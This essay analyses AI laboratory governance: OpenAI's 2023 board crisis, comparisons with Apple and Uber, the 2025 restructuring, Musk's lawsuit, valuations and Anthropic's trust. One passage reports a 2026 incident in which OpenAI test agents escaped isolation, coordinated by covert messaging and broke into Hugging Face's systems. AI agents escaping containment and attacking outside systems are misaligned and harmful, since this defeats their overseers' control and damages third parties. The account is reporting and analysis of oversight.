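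The lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and the governance scholar Charles Elson come close to this position in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog in January 2024. Their first lesson for boards, both for-profit and nonprofit, was that the law makes the board responsible for the business and the chief executive only its delegate. They added that serious doubts about a chief executive's candour could be grounds for dismissal, however valuable the executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in 2026 that a nonprofit's board may properly discharge a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was conventional.

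If the directors had both the authority and an acceptable reason to act, the fault must lie in how they acted. *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, from the business school INSEAD's publication INSEAD Knowledge, describes a board with limited experience and nobody senior enough in business to manage the relationship with Microsoft. It also says that the founders had set the board up to fail, and that the capped-profit subsidiary was "possibly the worst" structure they could have chosen. It suggests that the subsidiary should have had its own mission and board, and offers another model in the German engineering group Bosch, where a foundation is funded by dividends while a separate trust votes the shares. The article therefore supports a better-designed mission company, but still holds OpenAI's structure partly responsible.

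### What the board got wrong

The board never replaced the three directors who left in 2023. The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) reports that the remaining directors vetted four candidates for one of the seats and couldn't agree on any. With six directors, any three could block an appointment.

Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed or been suitably replaced. But one more vote for Altman wouldn't have blocked it, because four votes are a majority of seven as well as of six. He would have needed at least two more. A seventh director with experience of removing chief executives might still have told the others how to do it properly. The two sides couldn't agree on who should fill the empty seats, probably in part because the new directors could decide whether Altman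 kept his job.

The directors also never properly explained themselves. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the second statement they issued, on the Sunday, which blamed Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" but again gave no examples. Toner's first extensive public remarks came six months later, according to Fortune. The directors evidently could describe their reasons, since Murati texted Altman that night that they had "walked me through all the reasons", but they didn't do the same for the staff. McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

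Murati later testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever partly agreed, saying under oath that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". His memo had suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he didn't know whether the directors had spoken to any of them.

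Nobody had prepared the employees or Microsoft. Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way", a surprising misjudgement given that they had a share sale pending. The directors also acted without knowing what Microsoft, their largest backer, would do.

The directors had chosen a successor but hadn't secured her support. Field reports that the four directors signed the document removing Altman and appointing Murati on 16 November, the day before the announcement. By Sunday Murati was among the executives pressing the board to resign, according to Fortune (2023). Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realising that "she was the wind". The directors could have asked Murati before they signed whether she would defend the decision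 in public, though Toner's criticism may be fair, since Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. They replaced her overnight with Shear, and the staff listed this second change in two days among the complaints in their letter.

Sutskever then changed sides. The New York Times reports that Brockman's wife, Anna, urged Sutskever on the Sunday to reverse course. Hours later he signed the staff's letter, and at 5:15 on Monday morning he publicly expressed regret. The board lost no legal power, because three of the four remaining directors still supported the dismissal. But Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, was now asking for him back, and Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the directors seemed close to resigning.

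The remaining directors also wavered, agreeing in principle over the weekend to step down and then refusing. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson warn that a board which reverses itself mainly because of outside pressure will almost always lose credibility. They think a board should have the courage to reverse a decision that was based on bad information, but OpenAI's directors never said their information was bad.

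Some of these mistakes were harder to avoid than they look. If any of the four directors had changed their mind before Friday, the attempt would have ended. Anyone they consulted might have warned Altman, and Nadella would very likely have tried to stop them. These risks were a good reason for secrecy before the vote, but they did little to justify the silence that followed. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, neither could vote the decision down, and the directors could have sent the staff and Microsoft a written explanation that afternoon. The directors may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, but in that case they needed to decide before acting how much they could say.

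### Did the structure cause the mistakes?

A structural explanation fits the vacant seats better than it fits the other mistakes. A large shareholder would have had a motive to ask why a third of the board was missing and the votes to do something about it. OpenAI had no shareholders who could insist on a fuller or more experienced board, and nobody outside the board could break a tie over nominations. The lack of investor seats also helps explain why Microsoft was surprised, since a director from Microsoft would have known in advance.

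Fortune (2023) found governance specialists divided over whether OpenAI's nonprofit structure could ever have worked. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University called the structure "sensible" for OpenAI's strategy, but suspected that the pressure to make money from the technology was too great. *OpenAI and the Value of Governance*, by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, focused on the board's lack of a broad range of relevant experience.

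OpenAI's history suggests that its structure allowed a weak board but did not require one. D'Angelo joined the board within about two months of Musk's departure in February 2018, and Hoffman and Hurd later served under the same structure. By March 2024 the nonprofit's board had recruited a former head of the Gates Foundation and a former general counsel of Sony, and it still had no shareholders to answer to. According to the AI newsletter thezvi, the new members had the "gravitas" their predecessors lacked. However, the board made these appointments only after a revolt.

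Three people told The New York Times that researchers who went on to found Anthropic had asked the board in 2021 to push Altman out. Anthropic said there had been no attempt to oust him. If the three people are right, directors with the same legal powers as the 2023 board had heard a similar request and left Altman in place.

The other mistakes do not seem to follow from the absence of shareholders. A self-perpetuating board can publish its reasons, interview witnesses and make sure its interim chief executive supports it. An employee on a shareholder-elected board can also change sides.

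### Apple in 1985

Boards that answer to shareholders have also had ugly fights with founders. In 1985, Apple was a listed company whose shareholders elected its directors. Steve Jobs, its co-founder and chairman, was a large shareholder but did not control a majority of the votes. He also ran the division that made the Macintosh, whose revenues early that year were only 10% of the projection, according to Low End Mac.

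On 10 April the chief executive, John Sculley, threatened to resign unless the board removed Jobs from that division, according to Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history*. The meeting ran into a second day. The directors backed Sculley but let Jobs stay on as chairman. According to a recollection in the Computer History Museum's archive (2012), however, it was Jobs who forced the board to choose. In May Jobs planned to overthrow Sculley during a business trip to China. He tried to recruit an executive, Jean-Louis Gassée, who told Sculley, according to another entry in the Cult of Mac series. By 31 May Jobs was effectively out.

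Only the board, or shareholders willing to elect a different one, could have reversed Jobs's removal from Apple in 1985, and neither did. Jobs told Newsweek that year that he respected Sculley's right to make the decision (quoted in Poynter, 2014). Apple later pushed Sculley out too. It then bought Next, the company Jobs had started after leaving, for $400 million, and Jobs returned as an adviser (Fortune, 1997). He became interim chief executive later in 1997. His removal lasted about twelve years, but many people now think it was a mistake, so a board's ability to make a removal last doesn't show that its judgement was good.

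The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's directors had a harder task. Jobs wasn't the chief executive, so Apple's directors were supporting the person in charge and didn't have to find a successor.

### Uber in 2017

Uber, the ride-hailing company, is a closer match because its founder, Travis Kalanick, was also its chief executive. He had faced months of scandal over sexual harassment at the company, a lawsuit about stolen trade secrets and a program for evading regulators. According to the *Verified Complaint* (2017) that Benchmark, a venture capital firm, filed against him that August, Kalanick held about 16% of the votes and Benchmark about 20%, so neither could win a vote alone. In June 2016 Uber had added three seats to its eight-seat board and given Kalanick the right to fill them, but a year later all three were still empty.

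At Uber, the investors moved first. TechCentral's *Behind the dramatic departure of Uber’s CEO* (2017) describes a campaign of several weeks by Bill Gurley, Benchmark's representative on the board. On 20 June, two of his partners flew to Chicago and handed CEO Travis Kalanick a letter asking him to resign, backed by investors with about 40% of the votes. The investors also wanted independent directors in two of the three empty board seats, according to Inc42's *Uber Becomes Driverless, CEO Travis Kalanick Resigns Under Investor Pressure*. Kalanick agreed to resign after hours of discussion.

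Two days later Kalanick appointed himself to one of the empty seats. Benchmark sued, alleging that he had obtained the seats by hiding misconduct from the board and was now trying to pack it with allies and return as chief executive. Kalanick rejected the allegations. Other investors took his side and asked Benchmark to give up its board seat and sell most of its shares, Fortune (2017) reported. Fortune's *Benchmark Ratchets Up Fight Against Uber Co-Founder Kalanick* (2017) adds that Benchmark accused him of hampering the search for his successor. Uber found a successor at the end of August, about ten weeks after he resigned.

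| | Apple, 1985 | Uber, 2017 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the votes | Shareholders, who elected the board | Shareholders, none with a majority; Kalanick could fill three seats | The directors themselves |
| Who made the decision | The board, backing its chief executive | Investors with about 40% of the votes | Four of six directors |
| Who could reverse it | The board or the shareholders | The board, with Kalanick trying to gain seats on it | In law only the board; in practice staff and Microsoft |
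| What followed | A failed coup, then Jobs's departure; return after about twelve years | A lawsuit and a split among investors; Kalanick did not return as chief executive | Altman's return within five days |

Two famous cases are enough to show that electing directors doesn't prevent such fights, though not how often they happen under shareholder governance. Uber had vacant board seats, a founder accused of keeping things from the board, and investors in open conflict, and its crisis lasted far longer than OpenAI's. Fried and Reiter need to account for such cases when they claim that ordinary directors would probably have avoided the breakdown at OpenAI.

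Still, both removals held and OpenAI's did not, partly because Gurley spent weeks gathering support before anyone confronted Kalanick. Benchmark had to do that work because it had only a fifth of the votes. Uber had also relied on money from Benchmark's allies, so some of the investors Kalanick might have turned to for help were already asking him to leave. OpenAI's bylaws let four directors act without persuading anyone else, which made it easy for an inexperienced board to skip that preparation, and the directors hardly tried to win support.

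### If the board had handled it well

If the directors had interviewed Sutskever's witnesses, secured Murati's public support and given the staff a written explanation on Friday afternoon, the dismissal would have had a better chance of lasting, though perhaps still not a good one. Murati might have stayed on as chief executive, and Sutskever might not have changed his mind. Some employees might not have signed the staff's letter, since one of its specific complaints was about the "process" of the dismissal. But the share sale would still have been at risk, and Microsoft could still have offered everyone a job.

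Thompson's argument about bargaining power mostly holds, because even competent directors would have depended on one company's computers and on employees with a great deal to lose. The view that the crisis showed a failure of self-regulation holds about as well, for the same reason.

The charge that mission boards are reckless is much weaker. Its main evidence is how badly the weekend went, and the board's inexperience explains that at least as well as its devotion to a mission does.

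The remaining complaint about accountability is narrower than its supporters usually claim. Nobody outside OpenAI's board could make it fill its empty seats or vote it out when it blundered. A company could deal with vacancies without giving investors a vote. It could set a minimum number of directors and a deadline for replacing those who leave, and name an outside body to choose new ones if the board is deadlocked. But these rules would not let anyone remove a full and experienced board that used its authority badly.

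## Whom a mission board answers to, and how much power it has

Four members of OpenAI's board could dismiss the head of an $80 billion company without asking anyone, but they could not keep him out for a week. Critics of the board complained that it had too much power, while those who drew the opposite lesson complained that it had too little. Both complaints are accurate, because the first concerns the board's formal authority and the second concerns its ability to make a decision last.

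A board has legal power when courts, banks and business partners must treat its decisions as valid. OpenAI's directors had almost as much of this power as a board can have. But a decision lasts only if the people who must carry it out cooperate or the board can replace them. Four directors were enough to dismiss Altman, but keeping him out would have required a working staff, Microsoft's computers and new money from investors, none of which the board controlled. The employees also held shares, which made them even less likely to cooperate.

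A board in this position can start a conflict that it lacks the power to win. Letting investors remove the directors would curb the board's legal power, but it would make the board even weaker against investors. Someone other than the investors could hold the directors to account instead, and charity law already provides for that.

### The attorney general as humanity's representative

Humanity can't vote or bring a lawsuit, but a state attorney general can sue on its behalf. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also has authority because OpenAI holds charitable assets there.

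Nonprofit directors' duties to the charitable purpose limit what they can validly do. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, explains that a transaction that clearly threatens a Delaware charity's purpose or assets doesn't bind the charity. This is true even if directors with no personal interest in the transaction approved it.

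The Economist's description of the 2023 board as "answerable only to itself" is legally wrong, though closer to the truth in practice. A director who sincerely pursues the mission with reasonable care has probably met the legal standard, even if the result is a disaster. Fried and Reiter cite Roberto Tallarita's observation that attorneys general are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofit directors well. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, similarly doubts their resources and political will, and proposes a federal charter for leading AI laboratories, with one national authority approving their structures. Attorneys general are also slow. Delaware's later review of OpenAI's restructuring took more than a year, while the 2023 crisis lasted five days.

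Investors had even less legal power over the directors, and OpenAI had told them so. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that they could lose everything they put in, and that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". An investor who had read this could hardly claim that the board broke a promise by putting the mission first.

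But the warning limited only what investors could legally demand. They could still campaign for Altman's return, as Thrive Capital did, or refuse to fund the next round.

### Could destroying the company serve the mission?

Jason Kwon told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them (Toner, according to Sutskever) replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

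The reply was legally sound. OpenAI's charter, a public statement of its principles, counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else make AGI benefit everyone. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping a careful project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first. Greg Brockman likewise said on a podcast in 2019 that the "goal isn't to be the ones to build it". People who run an organisation with such commitments must be able to contemplate the end of its business.

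The director said only that destroying the company "could" fit the mission. Fried and Reiter write at one point that the old directors believed their mission required them to wipe out the company and its investors, which is much more than the remark supports. If the directors had chosen to destroy the company, they would have had to consider the law protecting a charity's assets, since the business was surely the nonprofit's most valuable asset. They would also have needed good evidence that humanity was better off without the company. Their complaints about Altman's honesty were a reason to replace him, but far from sufficient reason to close the company.

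In practice the reply was a blunder. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and had offered, or would soon offer, jobs to its staff. If OpenAI had collapsed, the work would have continued at a company whose directors answer to shareholders, and the nonprofit would have lost control of the technology. Destroying an AI company can make people safer only if it stops or slows something dangerous, and here it would probably have done neither. The director also said this to executives whose help the board badly needed. Kwon was wrong about the limits of the directors' duty, but letting OpenAI collapse that weekend would have been a poor way to fulfil it.

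### The attempt to end the nonprofit's control

In May 2023, six months before the crisis, Altman told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission. The features he listed included control by the nonprofit, limits on investors' profits, a board with a majority of independent directors, and a rule that the nonprofit would govern any AGI. Years earlier he had said, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole."

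In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to replace most of this arrangement with what it called "conventional equity". A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a large but non-controlling share and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. Fried and Reiter attribute the plan at least partly to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which they say had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company with an ordinary, uncapped for-profit one. OpenAI could have met that condition without ending the nonprofit's control, and later it did roughly that.

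The plan would have removed the board's legal power a year after staff and investors had shown how little the board could do with that power without their cooperation. A board with legal power can still get in investors' way, though, and here investors were asking the company to change its legal structure as well as its conduct.

The open letter of April 2025 urged the attorneys general to stop the plan. It argued that OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI go well, and that no amount of money for good causes would serve that purpose better than control of a leading AI company. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. The letter pointed out that shareholders can go to court to enforce this balance but the public can't, and that shareholders have an incentive to push it towards profit.

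On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. It said it had listened to civic leaders and talked with the offices of the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice said OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by both officials. The officials probably mattered more than the letter's signatories, because OpenAI needed the two offices not to object and the signatories had no power to block anything.

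This is the best evidence that a mission board can answer to somebody other than investors. Two state officials obstructed a change that OpenAI's chief executive wanted and made the company keep an arrangement it had tried to discard. But they had months to study a transaction that OpenAI couldn't safely complete without them. They would have much less influence over a hurried decision to release a model.

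Some opponents were still unhappy. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the letter, told Frazier that the reversal had "little impact" on the signatories' concerns, because the new company might still have no duty to put the public ahead of profit. OpenAI was also removing its profit caps.

### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general cleared a revised restructuring in the last week of October 2025, on conditions that each office set out in writing. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the previous structure.

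| | From 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can block decisions on safety |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned, later dropped | No |
| Right to govern AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None by default | None beyond its other powers |
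| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The main source for the terms is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The board keeps these powers as long as the Foundation holds the shares. Only the board can decide to give the shares up, and it must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control.

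Shareholders other than the Foundation gained a limited right to remove the company's directors. Removal takes two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. They can't choose the replacements, and they have no such power over the Foundation's own board. When the restructuring took effect, Microsoft owned 27% of the company, and other investors and employees owned 47%. Two-thirds of that combined 74% is a little over 49%, so if votes followed ownership, the others couldn't remove a director without Microsoft's support.

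Fried and Reiter think this right has little effect, because the Foundation can fill an empty seat with anyone it likes. Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could remove directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Both may be right, since a power that rarely changes who sits on a board can still make its members more careful about annoying investors.

The company's certificate of incorporation contains the strongest protection for the mission. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Shareholders can't hold directors liable for following this rule. On all other matters, directors have the usual duty of a public benefit corporation to balance different interests, and the law doesn't specify how much weight each deserves. While the company is unlisted, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of it can sue over how directors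 balance these interests, and they lose if any person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve the decision.

The directors' power therefore depends heavily on what counts as safety and security. Fried and Reiter expect these issues to come up in many AI projects, which would let the directors set profit aside very often. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly extending to matters such as lobbying, where profit and the mission could also conflict.

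The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the full scope of the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published it.

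Halting a release should be easier than dismissing a founder. The committee doesn't have to find a new chief executive or win the staff's loyalty, and a delay of a few weeks gives people little reason to resign. The terms also require the company to supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff and technology it reasonably needs for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, this would give the directors some of the practical means their predecessors lacked.

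The Foundation, however, has a financial incentive to favour the company's growth. It has a right to additional shares that takes effect if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Critics in 2023 wanted directors with something to lose, and the Foundation now has an enormous amount to lose, although its directors don't personally own the stake. Not For Private Gain warns that the prospect of more shares could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly.

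### The first year under the new terms

When the terms came out, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Dismissing Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed. Some evidence of success has emerged since then. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said the company had not resisted. OpenAI called him as a witness, and he gave few details of when or why the committee acted, so it is hard to tell whether these delays hurt the company.

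A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the events in September. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

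These were decisions about safety and security, on which the directors may consider only the mission. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help supervise the company, although it had hired people to give money away. If the committee has no staff, its part-time members must rely on the company's managers to tell them when something is wrong. The directors of 2023 also relied on managers, and some of them stopped believing what the managers told them.

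The Foundation's board also overlaps almost completely with the company board it is supposed to supervise. OpenAI says that shared directors prevent fragmented governance, and a director who sits on the company's board may well hear of problems sooner. But the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is a weak check if its board members would have to dismiss themselves. In July 2026, the Foundation appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a business that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

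The terms required that within a year a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. That left nine of its eleven directors on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published on the agreement's first anniversary, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It called the timing of Christiano's appointment, during an uproar over safety, closer to a public relations move than proactive governance. Even if that is true, Christiano has a vote and owes no duty to the company's shareholders. Two such directors can ask the other nine difficult questions but can't outvote them.

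The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists business deals that might compromise directors' judgement. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Brockman testified that he had taken no part in decisions on the deal. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. These ties don't prove that any director acted improperly, but they show that directors can have financial interests even when investors don't control the board.

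Its charge that the restructuring removed safety from the mission is less convincing. OpenAI did drop the word from one statement of its mission. But in April 2025, before the restructuring, the open letter quoted the main purpose in the nonprofit's legal articles as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", a phrase that doesn't mention safety. The new rule on safety decisions is also more specific than anything in that older wording.

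Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic. Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, Anthropic has its trust, and OpenAI has moved through several forms. Lévesque concludes that all three resolve any tension between mission and money in favour of money, largely because AI costs so much to develop. If this is right, both the fear that mission boards will ruin investors and the hope that they will restrain companies are overdone. But "any" is too strong, because Kolter's committee delayed models and four directors chose against their investors' interests in 2023. The directors' decision still fits Lévesque's broader argument, since the investors' interests prevailed in the end.

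Fried and Reiter, who fear guardians that do too much, doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat the events of 2023 soon. They note that the new directors were presumably chosen because people expected them to behave differently, and that engineers could take an abandoned project to a competitor. They think investors are still in danger, because the law lets a future board act just as drastically. So the directors have kept much of their legal power, and the main doubt is whether they will use it.

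### What happened when a donor sued

Donors may want to enforce a charity's mission because they paid for it. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman, Brockman and the organisation of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought well over $100 billion in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

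On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limits, which were two or three years depending on the claim, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

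Those time limits make it hard for a donor to decide when to sue a charity that changes gradually. Musk testified that he did not consider Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments breaches, because profits were still capped and the nonprofit was still in charge. He thought the breach came with Microsoft's much larger deal in 2023, and compared suing earlier to reporting a car stolen because somebody might steal it. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had known about the plans for a for-profit arm for years and had acted only when OpenAI became a serious competitor to his own AI company. A donor may have no grounds to sue over the first small change, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the damage is obvious.

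Musk also had trouble showing that his donations came with conditions. His former chief of staff, Sam Teller, testified that he had not heard of any, and OpenAI's lawyers said that no document backed Musk's account. A donor with a signed agreement specifying what the charity must not do would have had a stronger case. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI and his earlier interest in a for-profit version make him an unusual plaintiff, so his defeat doesn't show that every donor would lose, though few could afford to take such a case to trial.

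Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Since the jurors never decided his main accusations, winning the appeal would probably get him another trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had broken its promises.

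The attorneys general have OpenAI's written commitments from 2025, so they don't have to prove that they once gave it money on certain conditions. California's agreement requires any dispute to go to a court in San Francisco and can't end without the attorney general's consent. When the terms came out, Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's office has since announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Its investigators are much better placed than Musk was to find out what the safety committee knew and whether it did its job.

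## Whether investors lost money or stopped funding mission-governed companies

Investors can punish a charity's board immediately by withholding money, while an attorney general may take a year to act. Thompson thought a nonprofit parent made a company too unstable to make deals with. Anyone who agreed with him in November 2023 had reason to expect investors to avoid companies whose boards could override them.

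The prediction that investors would lose money or stop funding mission-governed companies has failed in its simplest form. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth many times what OpenAI was worth during the 2023 crisis. Investors may still pay less for such companies than they would for identical ones with ordinary boards, but that is much harder to check because those identical companies don't exist.

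### OpenAI's valuation since the crisis

When the directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt, but Thrive Capital bought employees' shares the following February at a valuation of $80 billion. The sellers had waited about three months for a price about 7% lower, a much smaller loss than the $80 billion of value that Brian Armstrong described as torched.

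| Date | What set the price | Valuation | Multiple of $86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Planned sale of employees' shares | $86 billion | 1.0 |
| February 2024 | Thrive Capital's purchase | $80 billion | 0.9 |
| October 2025 | Restructuring | About $500 billion | 5.8 |
| 2026 | Funding round | $852 billion | 9.9 |

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which put the value of the whole company at about $500 billion. At that valuation, Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had committed by 2023.

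An investor who bought at the $86 billion valuation may have made less than 9.9 times their money, because OpenAI has since issued new shares, diluting earlier stakes. If a 1% stake bought for $860 million in 2023 had shrunk to 0.7% by 2026, it would be worth about $6 billion, or seven times the purchase price. Early buyers also paid for a share of capped profits. OpenAI removed the caps in 2025, so part of the rise in value came from the change in terms rather than business growth.

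The later share prices don't show that the dismissal was harmless, because Altman was soon back and they valued a company whose mission board had lost. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have been worth if the dismissal had held and most of the staff had gone to Microsoft. If there was a one in three chance of this, to use a made-up number, and it would have made the shares worthless, investors faced an expected loss of about $29 billion that weekend, even if they lost nothing in the end.

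The crisis may even have reassured investors, since they saw money and staff defeat a board that had every legal power. Those who came later also bargained for better terms, as SoftBank did over the profit caps. The caps went and the nonprofit kept its power to choose the directors, which suggests that investors minded a limit on their returns more than they minded a mission board. (The two attorneys general had a lot to do with that result, so it is only a hint.)

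### Anthropic's trust and who can end it

Anthropic is a better test, because investors have bought its shares while its mission body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, still had its powers. The trust has seats for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. It owns one special share, which carries no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped draft the trust, explains that the trustees serve a purpose rather than a set of beneficiaries. That purpose, which matches Anthropic's own, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough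 can sue to enforce the trust, a right that OpenAI's investors never had over its board.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the company's filing that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose and advise the people who oversee the managers. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October 2026. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About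 the Vase, thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Critics who feared zealots in 2023 would probably find this group less alarming.

Anthropic's trust gained its power in stages, starting with one director out of five. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. One of them resigned the next month. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), notes that the seat was still empty on 7 October, which left the trust with three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive could usually break a tie. OpenAI's board also left seats empty, and the vacancies helped determine which directors could outvote the others.

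#### The override

In the 2023 version of the trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe that protected shareholders, and wrote that the required majority would grow over time. The watchdog project AI Lab Watch took the provision as a sign that the trust might be powerless, since Anthropic had not shown that trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried and Reiter thought the provision made Anthropic a safer investment than OpenAI.

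The rule for dissolving the trust seems to have changed with the stock market listing. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolution now requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and most of the voting shareholders. If so, any one co-founder can block it, and outside investors can't dissolve the trust on their own. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, hold shares that ordinarily carry no vote.

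This weakens Fried and Reiter's reason for preferring Anthropic, because its new shareholders can remove the guardians only with the founders' help. The founders have a financial reason to stop a reckless trust, since each holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so they may care less about the share price than most people with stakes that large.

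The founders also control almost everything that the trust does not. A company owned by the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Issuing new shares can't dilute those votes. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The special share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

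According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), one of the trust's four seats on the seven-seat board needs an additional approval. Without that seat, the trust would not have a majority, so its control of the board may depend on the approval.

### The offering of November 2026

Anthropic disclosed these arrangements to buyers. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in October, described a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" in which the trust would choose most of the directors. Later in the document, Anthropic warned that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

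Anthropic's filing also warned investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if it is not developed responsibly, and that the company could not be sure its own safeguards would work. Mowshowitz still thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

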